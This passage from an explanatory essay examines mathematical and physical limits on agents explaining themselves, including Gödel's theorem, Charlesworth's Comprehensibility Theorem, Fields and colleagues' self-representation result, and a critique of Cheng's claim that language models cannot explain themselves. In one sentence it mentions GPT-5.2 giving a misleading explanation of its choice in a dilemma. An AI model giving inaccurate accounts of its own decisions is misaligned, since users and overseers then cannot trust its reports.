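2. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it can prove "if this system is consistent, then *G*".
3. If it could also prove that it is consistent, it could prove *G*, which step 1 rules out.

An agent that accepts only what it can prove in such a system therefore can't prove that the system never leads to a contradiction. If it did find a proof, the system would be inconsistent, since an inconsistent system can prove any statement, including its own consistency and 0 = 1. A stronger system can sometimes supply the proof. For example, standard set theory proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but someone who doubts arithmetic will probably doubt set theory too.

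This limit matters if people want an agent to certify its own reasoning, but much less if they want explanations, because the agent can still list the axioms and rules that led to a decision, and another program can check each step. The grid agent isn't affected. Its rules cover a fixed number of cells and don't include Peano arithmetic, so an outside program could in principle check every possible set of labels for contradictions.

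### The Comprehensibility Theorem

Gödel's theorem says nothing useful about an agent that contradicts itself. Charlesworth wanted a limit that also covers agents that make mistakes, and in 2006 he published the Comprehensibility Theorem. Roughly, if an agent *A* can correctly deduce certain properties of a program *S*, then *A* can also deduce that *S* lacks *A*'s ability to solve halting problems. The terms have special meanings, which Charlesworth explains in the 2014 paper:

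- An **agent** is anything that receives questions coded as whole numbers and may give answers coded as whole numbers. It can be a person, a program or a group, and it can be wrong about most questions.
- The **program** *S* receives questions about whether other programs stop. It answers "stops" or "does not stop", or gives no answer, and it can also be wrong.
- To **correctly deduce** the required properties, *A* must give formal proofs in a system that extends Peano arithmetic and proves no false statement of arithmetic. For every program *P*, *A* must prove whether or not *S* gives a wrong answer about *P*. It must also prove what *S* answers, if the system allows such a proof, and that any output from *S* is an answer to the question. Finally, it must be able to draw a few simple conclusions from these results.
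- *S* **lacks *A*'s ability** if there is some program for which *A* can prove the right answer and also prove that *S* does not give it.

The proof uses a program similar to the agent at the fork. From *S*, one can build a program *S*′ that runs *S* to predict whether *S*′ will stop and then does the opposite. If *S* answers "stops", *S*′ runs forever, and if *S* answers "does not stop", *S*′ stops. *A* can prove that *S* is wrong in both cases and give the correct answer. If *S* gives no answer, *S*′ waits forever, and *A* can prove that it does not stop. In each case, *A* solves a problem that *S* does not. The argument works even if less than 1 per cent of *S*'s other answers are right.

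Now suppose *S* is an exact simulation of *A*. Then *A* would give the right answer about *S*′ but *S* would not, which is a contradiction. Therefore, no agent can correctly deduce all the required properties of a program that simulates it exactly.

To conclude that no agent can fully understand itself, Charlesworth needs a further assumption, which he calls Knuth's Thesis. The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote that people don't really understand something until they have taught it to a computer. In Charlesworth's version, fully understanding a physical phenomenon requires being able to make deductions about a program that accurately simulates it. If no program can simulate an agent, nobody can fully understand the agent by this standard. If such a program exists, then by the theorem, the agent cannot make all the required deductions about it. Charlesworth takes no position on whether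 the thesis is true.

Brcic and Yampolskiy list the theorem as proven but point out that comprehension here means producing proofs in a game about halting problems, a much higher standard than Knuth's remark suggests. Someone who has written a working route planner has taught route planning to a computer, but may be unable to prove anything about how the planner handles infinitely many questions. An agent that fails Charlesworth's standard can still correctly explain why it took the long way round three ghosts.

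### A limit from physics

*Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (Fields, Glazebrook and Levin, 2024) derives limits from physics instead of logic. It considers any finite system that exchanges information with its surroundings across a boundary that carries a limited number of bits. The system reads the boundary with measuring procedures, which the paper calls quantum reference frames. An everyday example would be a camera with the software that interprets its pictures.

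Their main theorem has four parts. A system can't use a measuring procedure to determine

- that procedure's size, how many bits it reads, or its complete pattern of inputs and outputs
- the same facts about any of the system's other procedures
- the size or the complete pattern of inputs and outputs of a procedure in any other system
- the same facts about a procedure in another component of the same system.

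The proof counts bits. Any procedure of interest needs more bits to build than it reads, so it can't read all of its own parts. For example, the grid agent's network reads 3,200 bits from a cell if each of the 400 pixels takes 8 bits, but its weights take about 1.6 million bits. The theorem is related to an older result by Edward Moore about black boxes, devices that people can test only from outside. Even if a box has output 0 in a million tests, the next test may give 1.

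Fields and colleagues conclude that no system can make its model of itself complete by adding another layer to observe the first. They acknowledge that a system can still have and use a self-model, but it can't build or test one purely by observing itself, so the model remains a rule of thumb that needs correction from outside. They expect neural networks to make up explanations of their own behaviour, as people do.

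These conclusions hold for agents that have to discover their own design through observation, but engineers can give an agent its design. The number 51,200 fits in 16 bits, so the agent can store how many weights its network has, even if the network could never count them. A separate program can also read the weights from a file, a few at a time, which amounts to opening the black box. Fields and colleagues reply that, by Rice's theorem, even having the program would not in general reveal everything it does. But Rice's theorem is about all programs, and the grid agent's network always finishes, so the agent can run it on any picture it is asked about.

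They also argue that a component that changes another component's software can't fully determine the effects, either beforehand or afterwards. It may still be able to determine some of them. For example, SAMI's second layer can truthfully report that it replaced Seoul with Atlanta, even if it can't list every later recommendation that the change affected. Similarly, the partial success of language models at detecting injected concepts is compatible with the theorem, which rules out only complete access.

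### Gödel's theorem and language models

Cheng (March 2026) claims in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* that language models cannot explain themselves because of Gödel's theorem. Cheng takes the theorem to establish that "a sufficiently complex formal system cannot fully describe itself from within".

Gödel's theorem shows that a consistent system leaves some statements unproved. It doesn't follow that the system can't describe itself, which Cheng's argument requires. Gödel's proof even depends on self-description, because *G* refers to the system's own rules and proofs. Kleene's theorem also shows that programs can describe themselves completely.

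The missing proofs also don't concern single decisions. Charlesworth notes that if a program stops on a given input, Peano arithmetic can prove that it stops and what it outputs. When a language model writes a sentence, it carries out a finite computation on its weights, the prompt and the random numbers that help choose the words. Peano arithmetic can therefore prove that this computation produces this sentence, though the proof would be far too long to read.

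Applying the theorem to the model's own statements also requires assuming that the model reasons without mistakes and only by formal rules. Charlesworth discusses these two assumptions for people, and psychological experiments contradict both. In some experiments on estimating magnitudes, a third of the participants gave answers that were off by roughly 30,000 per cent. Language models do not meet these conditions either, as GPT-5.2's misleading explanation of its choice in the swerving dilemma illustrates.

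Cheng also cites a 2024 paper by Ma, Wu and Han as showing that a sufficiently powerful learning algorithm must be uninterpretable "when facing certain objects". Even if this is right, the algorithm might be able to explain its decisions about other objects.

Cheng adds that a larger system could not solve the problem, because someone would then have to explain the larger system. But a person who wants to know why a small model refused a loan may not need a complete explanation of the program that analysed it. Cheng accepts that researchers can gain useful local understanding of a model, which is often enough to answer a question about one decision.

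The paper's main argument, which does not depend on Gödel, is that a complete set of readable rules for a language model would be an expert system, and that expert systems have proved weaker than language models. This shows at most that the rules people have written so far were weaker, not that every possible set of rules must be.

Others have used Gödel's theorems to argue that machines can never match human mathematicians. The forum essay *Paradigms for computation* associates this argument with Roger Penrose and John Lucas, and observes that computers are now getting good at mathematics. Douglas Hofstadter was more careful in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. According to Charlesworth, Hofstadter called the idea that we cannot understand our own minds a metaphorical analogue of Gödel's theorem, and the logician Torkel Franzén praised him for not presenting it as a consequence of the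 theorem.

### What each result rules out

| Result | What it rules out | Main assumptions | Does it limit the explanation of one past decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that defies its predictor | A predictor that is always right about every agent able to consult it | The agent can run the predictor on its own code and do the opposite | No, because the agent can no longer change the decision |
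| Rice's theorem | One method that decides a behavioural property for every program | Unlimited memory, and the method must always give the right answer | It doesn't limit a report of what happened, but it can limit a guarantee about all other inputs |
| Gödel's second theorem | A system's proof of its own consistency | The system is consistent, includes Peano arithmetic and has proofs that a program can check | No |
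| Comprehensibility Theorem | An agent's proofs of all the required properties of its own exact simulation | Formal proofs in a suitable system, plus Knuth's Thesis for any conclusion about full understanding | No |
| Theorem of Fields and colleagues | A complete self-model that a system builds and tests only by observing itself | A boundary with limited capacity, and procedures that need more bits to build than they read | It rules out a complete account based only on self-observation, but allows a partial one or one based on stored records |
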